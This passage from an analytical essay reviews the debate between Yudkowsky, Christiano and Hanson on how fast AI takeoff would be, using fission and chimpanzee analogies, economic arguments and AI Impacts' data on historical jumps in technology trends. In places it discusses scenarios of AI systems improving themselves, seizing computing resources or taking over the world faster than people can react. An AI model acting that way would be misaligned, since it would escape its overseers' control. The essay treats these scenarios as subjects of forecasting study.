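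Christiano objects that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific or engineering ability. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. Once it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because its managers had neglected an obvious improvement. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so if a simple change makes a system far more general, they will probably find it early, while the rest of the system is still weak.

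Yudkowsky grants much of this in his commentary in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He accepts that the curve should look somewhat different when people are selecting for generality, and finds it very plausible that the first general systems will be weaker than humans. But he thinks Christiano gives only a reason why the chimpanzee case might not carry over to AI, and then treats smooth progress as the default without defending it. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he argues, it reached a point where a modest change in design brought a huge gain in ability, so such points exist. AI developers could reach one too, and if the first to do so has only a weak system, that doesn't guarantee four or five years before somebody builds a strong one.

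Even if such places exist, we don't know how quickly developers would pass through one. Intermediate forms existed for about seven million years between the common ancestor and modern humans. One of them, *Homo erectus*, probably had language and spread across most of the Old World. Alexander converts this period into AI time by matching the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian to the decades since AI research began in 1955, which makes seven million years equivalent to about one year. He calls the comparison forced. A one-year transition is much slower than one that takes an afternoon, but it would still be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, since a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output.

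Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee case is weak evidence, which seems right. It is a single case, and it differs from AI development in the respect that the two sides dispute. It is a reason to take thresholds more seriously than the history of ships or engines would suggest, but it isn't enough to make a threshold likely.

### What the fission analogy shows

For self-improvement, Yudkowsky illustrates the idea of a threshold with nuclear fission. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Suppose two piles of uranium start with 1,000 neutrons each, and their multiplication factors are 0.999 and 1.001:

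| Generations | Neutrons at *k* = 0.999 | Neutrons at *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | about 22 million |

After ten generations, the reactions in the two piles differ by only 2%. After ten thousand, one has died out and the other has grown more than twenty-thousandfold. Christiano had argued that developers would build AIs that were passable at improving themselves before AIs that excelled at it. Yudkowsky used these two values of *k* to reply that the passable AI might come only a month, or an hour, before the one that excelled.

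The real example is the pile that Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. As they withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps, the neutron level rose after each step and then steadied. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky gives the pile's multiplication factor as 1.0006. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

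How fast growth is after crossing the threshold therefore also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky's fast scenario needs an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its own software or getting hold of existing computers. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would grow more slowly, like the reaction in the Chicago pile, which had to wait for delayed neutrons.

Anyone who understood the pile could also have seen the threshold coming well in advance. With a steady supply of stray neutrons, the neutron level settles at a value proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), so it is ten times as high at *k* = 0.99 as at 0.9, and ten times as high again at 0.999. Extending a graph of the level in a straight line would have given a badly wrong forecast, but a graph of one divided by the level against *k* is a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold. Fermi had calculated beforehand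 that the pile should become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium.

Yudkowsky draws a similar lesson, arguing that Fermi was safe because he understood neutrons, and that we have no comparable understanding of what makes a mind better at improving minds. He adds in a footnote that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. The numbers show that small changes in an input can produce enormous changes in output, but we would need separate evidence to know whether AI research has such a threshold.

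### Do gains in intelligence compound?

Yudkowsky argues that AI progress would compound. People made all the technological progress in recorded history with essentially the same brains. They reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers in more tools and more people, but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI doing research could reinvest its gains in improving itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper. He also describes the opposite case, an "intelligence fizzle", in which each small gain in performance needs several times as much computing power as the last, so an AI working on itself soon runs out of worthwhile improvements. The results of models of AI-run research depend on the balance between compounding and these diminishing returns.

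Alexander finds the comparison with *k* confusing because intelligence has no equivalent of neutron loss. Once an AI has improved itself it stays improved, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is above the threshold in some sense. He imagines Elon Musk with an unlimited lifespan and an exact computer copy of his brain that he can edit. Musk might need a year to find a change that raised his IQ by one point. The next point might take longer, because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. The speed of a takeoff depends on how long each gain takes, which the example leaves open.

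AI research is also already improving AI, with people doing most of the work and tools such as coding assistants saving them time. Christiano therefore expects AI to take over from human researchers when it is about as productive as they are. If human-led research is doubling AI's abilities about once a year by then, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He questions the assumption that AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

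Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can measure the speed of AI progress well enough to say when two rates of progress are equal. He also points out that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is very short on an evolutionary timescale. But this compares a fast process with the timescale of the slow one it replaced, and Christiano argues that the changeover happens when the two are moving at similar speeds.

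For a sudden takeoff, Yudkowsky needs a period when better AI hardly helps with AI research, followed by a system that can do all of it. Alexander thinks this is unlikely. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so some levels of ability are evidently enough for two thirds of the research but not the rest. If AI passes through those levels over several years, people will see research speeding up. The assumption that AI will hardly help until it can do everything seems the weakest step in Yudkowsky's case, unless the remaining third of the research holds back the rest until AI can do that too.

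### Why the market might miss the decisive step

Even if there is a threshold, competition might spread out its effects. Christiano reasons that if someone will spend a certain sum on training an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much six months earlier on a weaker one that could transform it. Investors would want those six months of profit, and everyone else would see the results.

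Yudkowsky replies that this requires investors to know which line of research will be profitable. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could discover but few have. If the route to general intelligence is a secret, one company could spend $1 billion on it before anybody else had spent $100 million. The Wright brothers' spending on their aeroplane was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and Yudkowsky puts the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, at about 15 people. He argues that even a large technology industry may leave some promising paths unexplored.

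He also doubts that weaker systems would earn much, because regulators and established interests block most modest improvements. His example is e-gold, an early digital currency. There was no point in making a slightly better version because e-gold was already illegal, so someone had to invent Bitcoin, which the authorities couldn't easily stop. If AI faces similar obstacles, investors could be right to see little profit in the intermediate systems, and they would never provide the money that was supposed to fill the gap.

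Christiano thinks such gaps are typical of fields with little money in them. On his account, AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory entered a contest that individual programmers had been leading, and even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expected investment in AI to grow until giant wins of this kind were hard to find. He conceded in Yudkowsky and Christiano that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. So this part of the dispute depends on how much people spend on AI and how widely they spread it, both of which we can observe.

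### Why a fitted trend could fail

Yudkowsky's objection to trend extrapolation resembles one that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. That relationship held while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, but when the bank stopped, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to model the causes of a trend, because the trend may not hold if those causes change.

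Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of computing power followed the same line even after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards, because the doubling time depends on how fast the engineers think. Suppose human engineers take 18 months to double computing speed, and engineers running on the new computers then think twice as fast. The next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and the infinite series takes 36 months in total. Yudkowsky thinks the old trend would become a lower limit, though he doesn't believe this calculation as a numerical forecast.

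Hanson distrusted this reasoning because it relies on quantities nobody can measure, such as the underlying difficulty of making chips. He thought people should test new concepts on familiar matters before applying them to a distant future, and he preferred to compare AI with earlier changes in the rate of economic growth. Yudkowsky answered that everyone who uses this method chooses a different comparison. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. Such comparisons work well for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping is much like last year's.

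This is a good argument against extending a curve without asking what produces it. It is a much weaker argument that careful forecasters would be surprised, because they can assign some probability to a break in the trend, as the two-model forecaster did. Yudkowsky himself predicted a break when he said that Moore's Law would speed up.

### The "no fire alarm" argument

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* also addresses how people react when evidence does appear. Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire as the room began to fill with smoke. Five of eight groups of three failed to react, even when they were coughing. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.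 Each person was looking to see whether anyone else was alarmed. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky expects AI to produce warning signs, but he thinks people will always be able to dispute what they mean. The first impressive things machines do will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo showed more general progress, but nobody could prove it, and others could reasonably say that Go had also turned out to be easy.

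This argument is about agreement, so it would hold even if some forecasters saw the takeoff coming and said so. His prediction that experts will be surprised needs separate support, and for that he relies mainly on mistaken remarks by Wilbur Wright about flight and Fermi about fission. A commenter on the essay interpreted such cases differently. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Your last estimate will be far too high, although you made no mistake in reaching it.

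The same idea applies to Wright. Suppose inventions that experts expect to take fifty years have a constant 2% chance of arriving in any year. About 4% of them will then arrive within two years. People will retell those cases, so a few famous examples are compatible with the experts' probabilities being accurate. To show that experts usually predict inventions too late, Yudkowsky would need to count the inventions that took as long as people expected, or longer.

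He also gives reasons why experts might be biased towards long estimates. He says researchers judge how far away something is by how hard it would be with today's tools. He estimates that one graduate student can do in a week roughly anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier, but researchers don't feel that their work has become easier, because work at the frontier is always hard. At a conference where prominent AI researchers agreed that general AI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody would do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50% to 60%, and within months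 researchers had reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that neither prediction had failed when he told the story. He argued that people who couldn't say what was impossible in two years had no basis for confidence about ten. That is a fair criticism of the panel, though long-range forecasts are sometimes easier than short-range ones, as climate can be easier to predict than weather. He also cited the survey in which a change of wording moved researchers' median estimate from 44 years to 121, but that result is less striking than it looks. The researchers who gave the later date had first estimated dates for four particular occupations and then for one they expected machines to take over especially late. Another commenter suggested that they chose a distant date for all occupations mainly to stay consistent with those answers.

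### Timing and outcome

Yudkowsky thinks people can rarely predict the timing of a major invention with confidence more than a year or two ahead, but can sometimes say useful things about its consequences. He says we probably can't know when an intelligence explosion will happen, but he hopes we can work out whether self-improvement would take off at all. Similarly, someone might know that adding more uranium bricks will eventually start a chain reaction without knowing how quickly the bricks will arrive.

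Wright's and Fermi's mistakes are evidence only about timing. Yudkowsky accepts that if nobody can forecast the timing, nobody can be confident that powerful AI is close. The comparison with chimpanzees is evidence only about the outcome, which includes the length of the takeoff. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last years, months, days or seconds, and that he was greatly uncertain what signs the AI would give during it. Forecasters would have a good deal of time to react if it lasted years, but none if it lasted seconds.

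Yudkowsky's confidence about the outcome is also harder to justify than Fermi's was. Fermi could predict what his pile would do because he had a tested theory of neutrons. Yudkowsky accepts that there is no equivalent theory of intelligence, so he has to rely on the general argument that better minds would be better at improving minds.

### Can anyone score this view?

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano complains most persistently that Yudkowsky's view predicts strange events only at the end and nothing unusual before then. He argues that if Yudkowsky wants to say events have surprised gradualists, he should state beforehand what he expects. When they discussed Codex, an early AI coding assistant from OpenAI, Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five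 years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against a detailed forecast from Christiano, but Christiano wanted a single number that each could bet above or below.

Someone who believes that something is unpredictable can still be scored if they express that belief as probabilities. Suppose Christiano gives a 60% chance each year that some measure of AI's value will stay within a narrow band around its trend, and Yudkowsky gives 30%. Each year it does, Yudkowsky is surprised by one bit more than Christiano, which adds up to five bits after five such years. In a year when the measure leaves the band, Yudkowsky does better by about 0.8 bits. He seems to accept this standard, since he wrote in 2013 that people who call everything unknowable may score fewer predictive points than they could. But he was reluctant to give numbers, because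 he thought the near future was hard to predict and his confidence was about the end of the process. The two eventually found something to bet on, an AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

They also disagreed about the past. Christiano thought the predictions that Yudkowsky's views implied for 2015 to 2020 had been much more wrong than right. Yudkowsky thought events had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than he himself had predicted, and he counted that as an error in his own forecast. Neither had written down probabilities that could settle the disagreement.

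Yudkowsky did commit himself on one point. When Christiano described a future in which the AI industry had invested trillions of dollars in research, probably had trillions in revenue, and was driving a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Later in the same conversation, he said that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research and the decisive system might still be an odd prototype off to one side. That reply removes one way to refute the theory, but it also makes the theory less probable, because the more money and people go into the search, the less likely it is that everyone else has overlooked the right prototype.

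## The argument that a takeoff would be visible in advance

Gradualists doubt that a decisive AI prototype could appear in a large industry without useful relatives. They expect people to be using and paying for weaker versions well before anyone builds it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made the best-known case for this, which rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first.
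2. If the prize is large, somebody will build the worse version and put it to use.
3. In a field with plenty of people and money, few cheap and decisive improvements go undiscovered for long.
4. So weaker AI will change the economy and the research process before very powerful AI exists, and forecasters can watch this happen.

The premises are about what usually happens, so the conclusion can only be probable, and Christiano treats it that way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He has given about a 30% chance to world output doubling in one year without first doubling in four, and perhaps 10% to 20% to the more extreme events that Yudkowsky describes. Forecasters on Metaculus mostly agreed with him. At the time of the article, they gave Christiano's criterion a 69% chance of being met, down about 4% after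 the debate. So someone who shares Christiano's view still has good reason to prepare for a fast takeoff.

### Hanson and the 2008 debate

Hanson had defended a gradual takeoff ten years earlier, for somewhat different reasons. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when many people invented and improved many technologies, and each one helped with the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The world changed within decades, but there was no single moment when it industrialised. Hanson thought intelligent machines would also need many small innovations, and that firms would buy or copy most of them from one another, so a project that kept its work to itself would have to out-invent everyone else combined.

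This is mainly an argument against one project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson could accept that the whole economy might speed up enormously, as he thought it had with farming and industry, so long as many firms sped up together.

Parts of Hanson's position now look wrong. He expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of scanned human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that events have also refuted Hanson's expectation that AI abilities would stay specialised and that every breakthrough would have a close rival. He cites AlphaGo, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 counts against the idea that general ability needs many separately built parts, since a single network learned a wide range of tasks by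 predicting text. But other companies soon built similar models, as Hanson's view of shared innovation would suggest.

Christiano disagrees with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, including those about how many parts a mind needs. He thinks these claims distract from the simpler point that a slightly worse version usually comes first.

### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano argues that if some AI could improve itself enough to take over the world in a day, then years earlier there was probably one that could have done it in a month. The earlier system would have taken over first. The same reasoning applies to the one-month system and to each slower system before it, so on this view the AI that transforms the world will be about the slowest one capable of doing so.

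Yudkowsky replies that a precursor can have 95% of the technology and less than 10% of the effect. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of working out the shapes of proteins, but the first AlphaFold was not.

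Christiano claims that earlier systems could do practically the same things as later ones, however they worked. He says he has no strong view about systems that contain 90% of the technology, so the Amazon example doesn't address his claim. AlphaFold is harder to dismiss. The first version did the same task less well, so its scores showed that progress was under way, but not how accurate a program had to be before biologists would rely on it.

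He also compares the value of an invention with the cost of the research behind it. He would be surprised if a research programme produced something worth far more than it cost, though not by a tenfold return in a case chosen because it went well. He argues that if a system that could end the world can appear without warning, then products that earn $100 billion a year should sometimes appear without warning too.

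Christiano thinks the size of a jump depends on whether developers build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a very big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before. In 2021, for example, he considered Codex a radically better demonstration than any earlier coding assistant, but still not useful.

### Why a crowded field should progress smoothly

Christiano thinks it is easier to make large improvements in things that people haven't spent much money on. An AI project can go from failing to working overnight when someone tells its developers about a standard technique they had missed. He says this will happen all the time to individual projects, but rarely to the best systems in the field, whose developers have already found the easy gains. One of his favourite examples of gradual progress is chess engines. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky,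 he asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of their strength over time and say whether neural networks made a noticeable jump in it.

Progress may be steadier in a larger field. Suppose a field's progress each year is the sum of separate, equally valuable discoveries that arrive at random. If the field averages four discoveries a year, its annual progress will typically differ from the average by about 50%. If it averages 400, the difference will be about 5%. But this holds only if no single discovery is worth hundreds of the others, and Yudkowsky thinks the key to general intelligence could be such a discovery.

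A smooth overall trend can also hide the separate discoveries that sustain it. Gwern describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves, in which each new approach improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Alexander suggests that the technology industry's profits may have grown steadily because smartphones and online shopping took over as personal computers matured. The trend continues only if somebody finds the next approach, which is more likely, but not certain, when many people are looking.

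The boundaries between fields are also unclear. When the Wright brothers started, many people were working on flight, if balloons and airships count, but few were working on powered aeroplanes. After almost any breakthrough, someone can say that the inventors were alone in a small field. If gradualists can redraw the boundary afterwards, no invention could count against their view.

Christiano has an answer that doesn't depend on the boundary. He says a new approach usually starts out worse than the one it will replace, and needs a lot of work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice until it has overtaken the old approach. In a big one, people usually start investing heavily well before then, as he thinks they did with solar power, digital computers and early cars. Forecasters can then track how quickly both approaches are improving and estimate when the new one will overtake the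 old.

Start-ups are a weak counterexample. Small companies sometimes outcompete large ones, but a company that reaches a value of $1 billion in a few years is still tiny beside the world economy. Successful start-ups also attract more attention than failed ones, so a fair test would use the combined results of all start-ups. The Wright brothers are a better example of people with money overlooking an important path. Even so, their first aeroplane had little commercial value, and other people had years to notice and improve on it before flying changed how most people travelled.

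Yudkowsky can imagine the decisive AI system coming from the crowded centre of the "gold rush", though he says this sounds less like the history he knows. He also doubts that competition removes large advantages quickly. He asked Christiano how Nvidia could sell its chips at ten times their cost, as Christiano had estimated. Christiano replied that the lead had not been worth much while few people bought the chips for anything except games, and predicted that competitors would wear the markup down. Instead, Nvidia's profit margins rose as demand for AI chips grew. Anyone could see Nvidia's lead, but Christiano had expected competition to work faster than it did.

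### Slow adoption

Precursors might exist without having much effect on the economy. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky has seriously said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Even if the technology were ready a few years before that, governments could take longer to approve it. Flawless machine translation wouldn't open borders to trade and migration, because language isn't the only barrier, and AIs that could build houses would still need permission to build them.

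Christiano replies that adoption should speed up as AI improves. Today's systems are slow to deploy and very powerful ones will be quick, so he expects deployment times to be intermediate for systems in between. He says AI could also help people make factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers. Some places may refuse to build them, but he thinks it unlikely that the whole world will. Yudkowsky is less hopeful, because rich countries all restrict migration and make the same regulatory mistakes without coordinating.

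AI might have large effects even if most firms don't adopt it. Christiano estimated in 2021 that Google was about 1% of the US economy, and imagined Google and its peers growing to 10–20%. Those companies could use AI in their own research and data centres while hospitals and builders were still waiting for approval.

Slow adoption is a strong reason not to rely on GDP for warning, but a much weaker reason not to rely on AI revenue, investment or the speed of AI research, because rules about housing and medicine have little effect on them. Yudkowsky himself said that if he were betting on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, but agreed that if AI were clearly the cause, it would look like the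 beginning of Christiano's scenario.

### Precursors inside laboratories

The public may not know about the most important precursors. Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes a long time. In one of his scenarios, a company uses an AI in a dozen internal experiments and then lets the next version work on itself. When the results look good, the company gives that version ten times as many chips while staff are still debating whether to tell an outsider.

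Christiano accepts that the public sees progress in steps, whose size depends on fairly arbitrary decisions about when to release. If a large team works privately for a while before announcing anything, its members can see steady improvement while everyone else sees a jump. In 2021 he thought such surprises were becoming rarer as the field grew.

Secrecy would matter more as progress sped up. Suppose a company releases its models six months after building them. If some measure of ability doubles every year, the best private model scores about 1.4 times as high as the best public one. If it doubles every two months, the private model scores eight times as high. Forecasters outside the company could therefore know least about the most advanced models when they most needed to know about them, unless the company published results from its internal models.

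### A last bottleneck

The work that still requires people could also limit the speed of AI research until AI can do all of it. Suppose AI does its share of the research 100 times as fast as people would. If that share is half the work, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, because people still take as long as before to do the rest. At 90% it goes about nine times as fast, at 99% about 50 times, and at 100% it goes 100 times as fast. If the share rises through these levels over several years, forecasters will see research speeding up long before AI does all the work. If the share stays at 50% and then goes straight to 100%, research will suddenly speed up about fiftyfold.

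Christiano expects something closer to the gradual case. He thinks that by the time people leave a process, they will be improving its output only modestly. Alexander likewise imagines AI research needing less and less human work, until a breakthrough takes only 0.001 hours of human work and removing that remainder makes little difference. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook people at Go.

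In 2018, Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed arguments for expecting a discontinuity around human-level AI. One related argument is that a system may need several skills before it can replace a worker, and may already be far better than people at the others by the time it gains the last one. Its usefulness could then jump. One reply is that a person can supply the missing skill, so much of the gain would appear earlier, when people and AI work together. Grace found no argument on the list strong enough to make a large jump more likely than the low rate for technology in general.

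Christiano makes an important exception for cases where people refuse to use AI in AI research, or something other than its ability prevents them, and then they suddenly start. He thinks a very fast takeoff is likely in those cases. A long ban followed by a sudden reversal might cause one. Forecasters might still see that the systems were capable, but they couldn't tell from the pace of research what would happen when the restrictions ended.

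### How much notice forecasters would get

If the gradualist argument is right, forecasters should be able to tell that progress is accelerating, but not exactly when AI will overtake people. Christiano's method is to compare what AI contributes with what people contribute, and estimate when the two will be equal. In this invented example, people's contribution stays at 100 units a year while AI's doubles every year:

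| Year | AI's contribution | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 102 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 4% |
| 4 | 16 | 116 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 132 | 14% |
| 6 | 64 | 164 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 228 | 39% |

Tracking AI's contribution reveals a steady doubling from the start, but someone who tracks only the total might dismiss the first three years of growth as ordinary variation. If the 7% growth in year 4 alerted them, they would have a little over two and a half years left before AI overtook people.

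The date would remain uncertain even for the forecaster with better data. In year 0, AI needs about 6.6 more doublings to match people. If each doubling could take 9 to 15 months, AI could catch up in five to eight years. By year 4, the range has narrowed to between two and just over three more years. AI could catch up sooner, because Christiano expects it to speed up its own development and the table assumes that it doesn't.

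Gradual progress can also be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson assumes general AI arrives by 2100 and gives about a 50% chance that takeoff by his measure will last less than three years, a 25% chance that it will last less than one year, and a 10% chance that it will last less than three months. He warns that these numbers aren't robust, especially the last.

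Christiano's economic test would allow even less notice from growth figures. Suppose world output grows by 3% a year for three years, then by about 83%, and then by 100%. Output has doubled over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as gradual, even though only one unusual year came before the first one-year doubling. Christiano doesn't expect this path.

Christiano expected other signs to come first, including hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research and soaring prices for what chipmakers need. Yudkowsky doubted that people would respond sensibly even to obvious signs. He complained that rich countries stopped trying to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic once they had most of the doses they needed. Christiano thought the situation would probably be clearer to everyone in the last six months before a catastrophe, while Yudkowsky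 was more pessimistic about whether people would notice.

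## How often technologies and AI systems have jumped off their trends

Yudkowsky and Christiano both support their arguments with hand-picked inventions, which can't show how often technologies jump. AI Impacts tried to count the jumps. Its researchers gathered developments with a reputation for being abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one they looked for a quantity with a usable record, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of the tallest building and deaths from syphilis.

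They then went through each record one data point at a time and compared every new point with what the earlier trend implied. They usually treated the trend as an exponential or a straight line. For a straight line, the size of a jump in years is

(new value − previous value) / (earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, are a real example. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record for the highest such temperature had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year. It stood at 35 K in 1986, and in 1987 a new material reached 93 K. At the old rate, that 58 K gain would have taken 141 years, so the jump put the record about 140 years ahead of its trend.

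Grace (2020) reported results for 37 trends. Ten events had each caused a jump of more than a century that Grace judged "robust", meaning that the new point fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Five more had caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The investigation's main page, which counts 38 trends, gives much larger totals because it includes jumps away from patchy or irregular records and counts an event once for each trend it affected. For example, the first non-stop transatlantic flight set one record for carrying passengers and another for carrying bombs.

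| | All jumps | Robust jumps only |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Jumps of a hundred years or more | 39 | 14 |
| Events behind the jumps of ten years or more | 63 | 15 |
| Events behind the jumps of a hundred years or more | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with a jump of ten years or more | 20 | 16 |
| Trends with a jump of a hundred years or more | 15 | 12 |

The stricter count is the better guide. In the cotton record, two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear as a jump of over a thousand years, but so little data survives from that period that the machines in between may be missing.

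Even the stricter count gives only a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general jump, because the researchers searched for jumps. In their sample, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any given year. At that rate, someone following 50 unrelated measures would have a 5% chance of seeing at least one such jump within a year and a 39% chance within a decade. The chance for any single measure would be only 1% over a decade. On average, these jumps still accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

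Jumps were also more common in "product features", such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, than in other measures. In Grace's announcement, 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and 22 other measures averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother when many people are working directly on the thing being measured. For example, the altitude record jumped in 1918 because nobody had been trying to break it. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile. The army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy to do it.

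Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 K a year after 1986, about 14 times as fast as before. If this pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, though Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

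Only two of the trends came from AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-labelling contest, which the neural network AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend, but the trend covered only two years.

### Did informed people see the jumps coming?

Nuclear weapons are among the most extreme cases in the collection. Grace (2015) writes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as potent. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump with about 7,000 years of progress in power per kilogram at the earlier rate. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend give more than 3,000 years.

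Anyone who extrapolated from gunpowder and TNT would have badly underestimated the power of the first nuclear weapons. But physicists mostly came to believe that such weapons were plausible from about 1939, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, which suggests that the United States may have spent so much on them because people could see a large jump ahead. The Manhattan Project's scientists relied on physics rather than the trend in chemical explosives. They knew that a nucleus held far more energy than a chemical bond, but were unsure whether and how soon they could release it. Wartime secrecy hid their progress from almost everyone else, so the bomb surprised most of the world even though it was the project's stated goal.

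The atomic bomb may not have been a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars, while each additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with the cost of the factories included. The evidence is weak, partly because the TNT price covers only the explosive and not the rest of a conventional bomb. But a forecaster who tracked explosive power per dollar might have seen nothing unusual in 1945.

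The jump in speed from intercontinental missiles was more predictable. In 1957 they raised the record speed for getting a weapon across the Atlantic from a few hundred knots to about 10,000, equal to around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start out very fast to travel far enough, at roughly 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing. The first missile to make the crossing was bound to break the record by a huge margin unless aeroplanes had caught up by then. Rockets had been getting faster for years, and Grace thinks someone who watched that trend could have predicted the jump. It couldn't have been predicted from the ocean-crossing record alone, because rockets didn't appear in that record until they could make the whole trip.

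Physicists understood the best available theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1986, a material superconducted at 35 K. This was only slightly above the old trend, but it showed that the supposed limit was wrong, and researchers quickly began testing similar materials. The record jumped to 93 K the next year. A forecaster who judged the 1986 result by its distance from the trend line would have paid it little attention and been astonished by the later jump. Considering what the result meant for the theory would at least have led them to widen their range, though they would have had only months to do it.

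These cases suggest that forecasters should also track contenders too weak to appear in the main record and take small violations of a theory seriously, but they don't show that people usually manage to do this.

### Sudden abilities on a smooth curve

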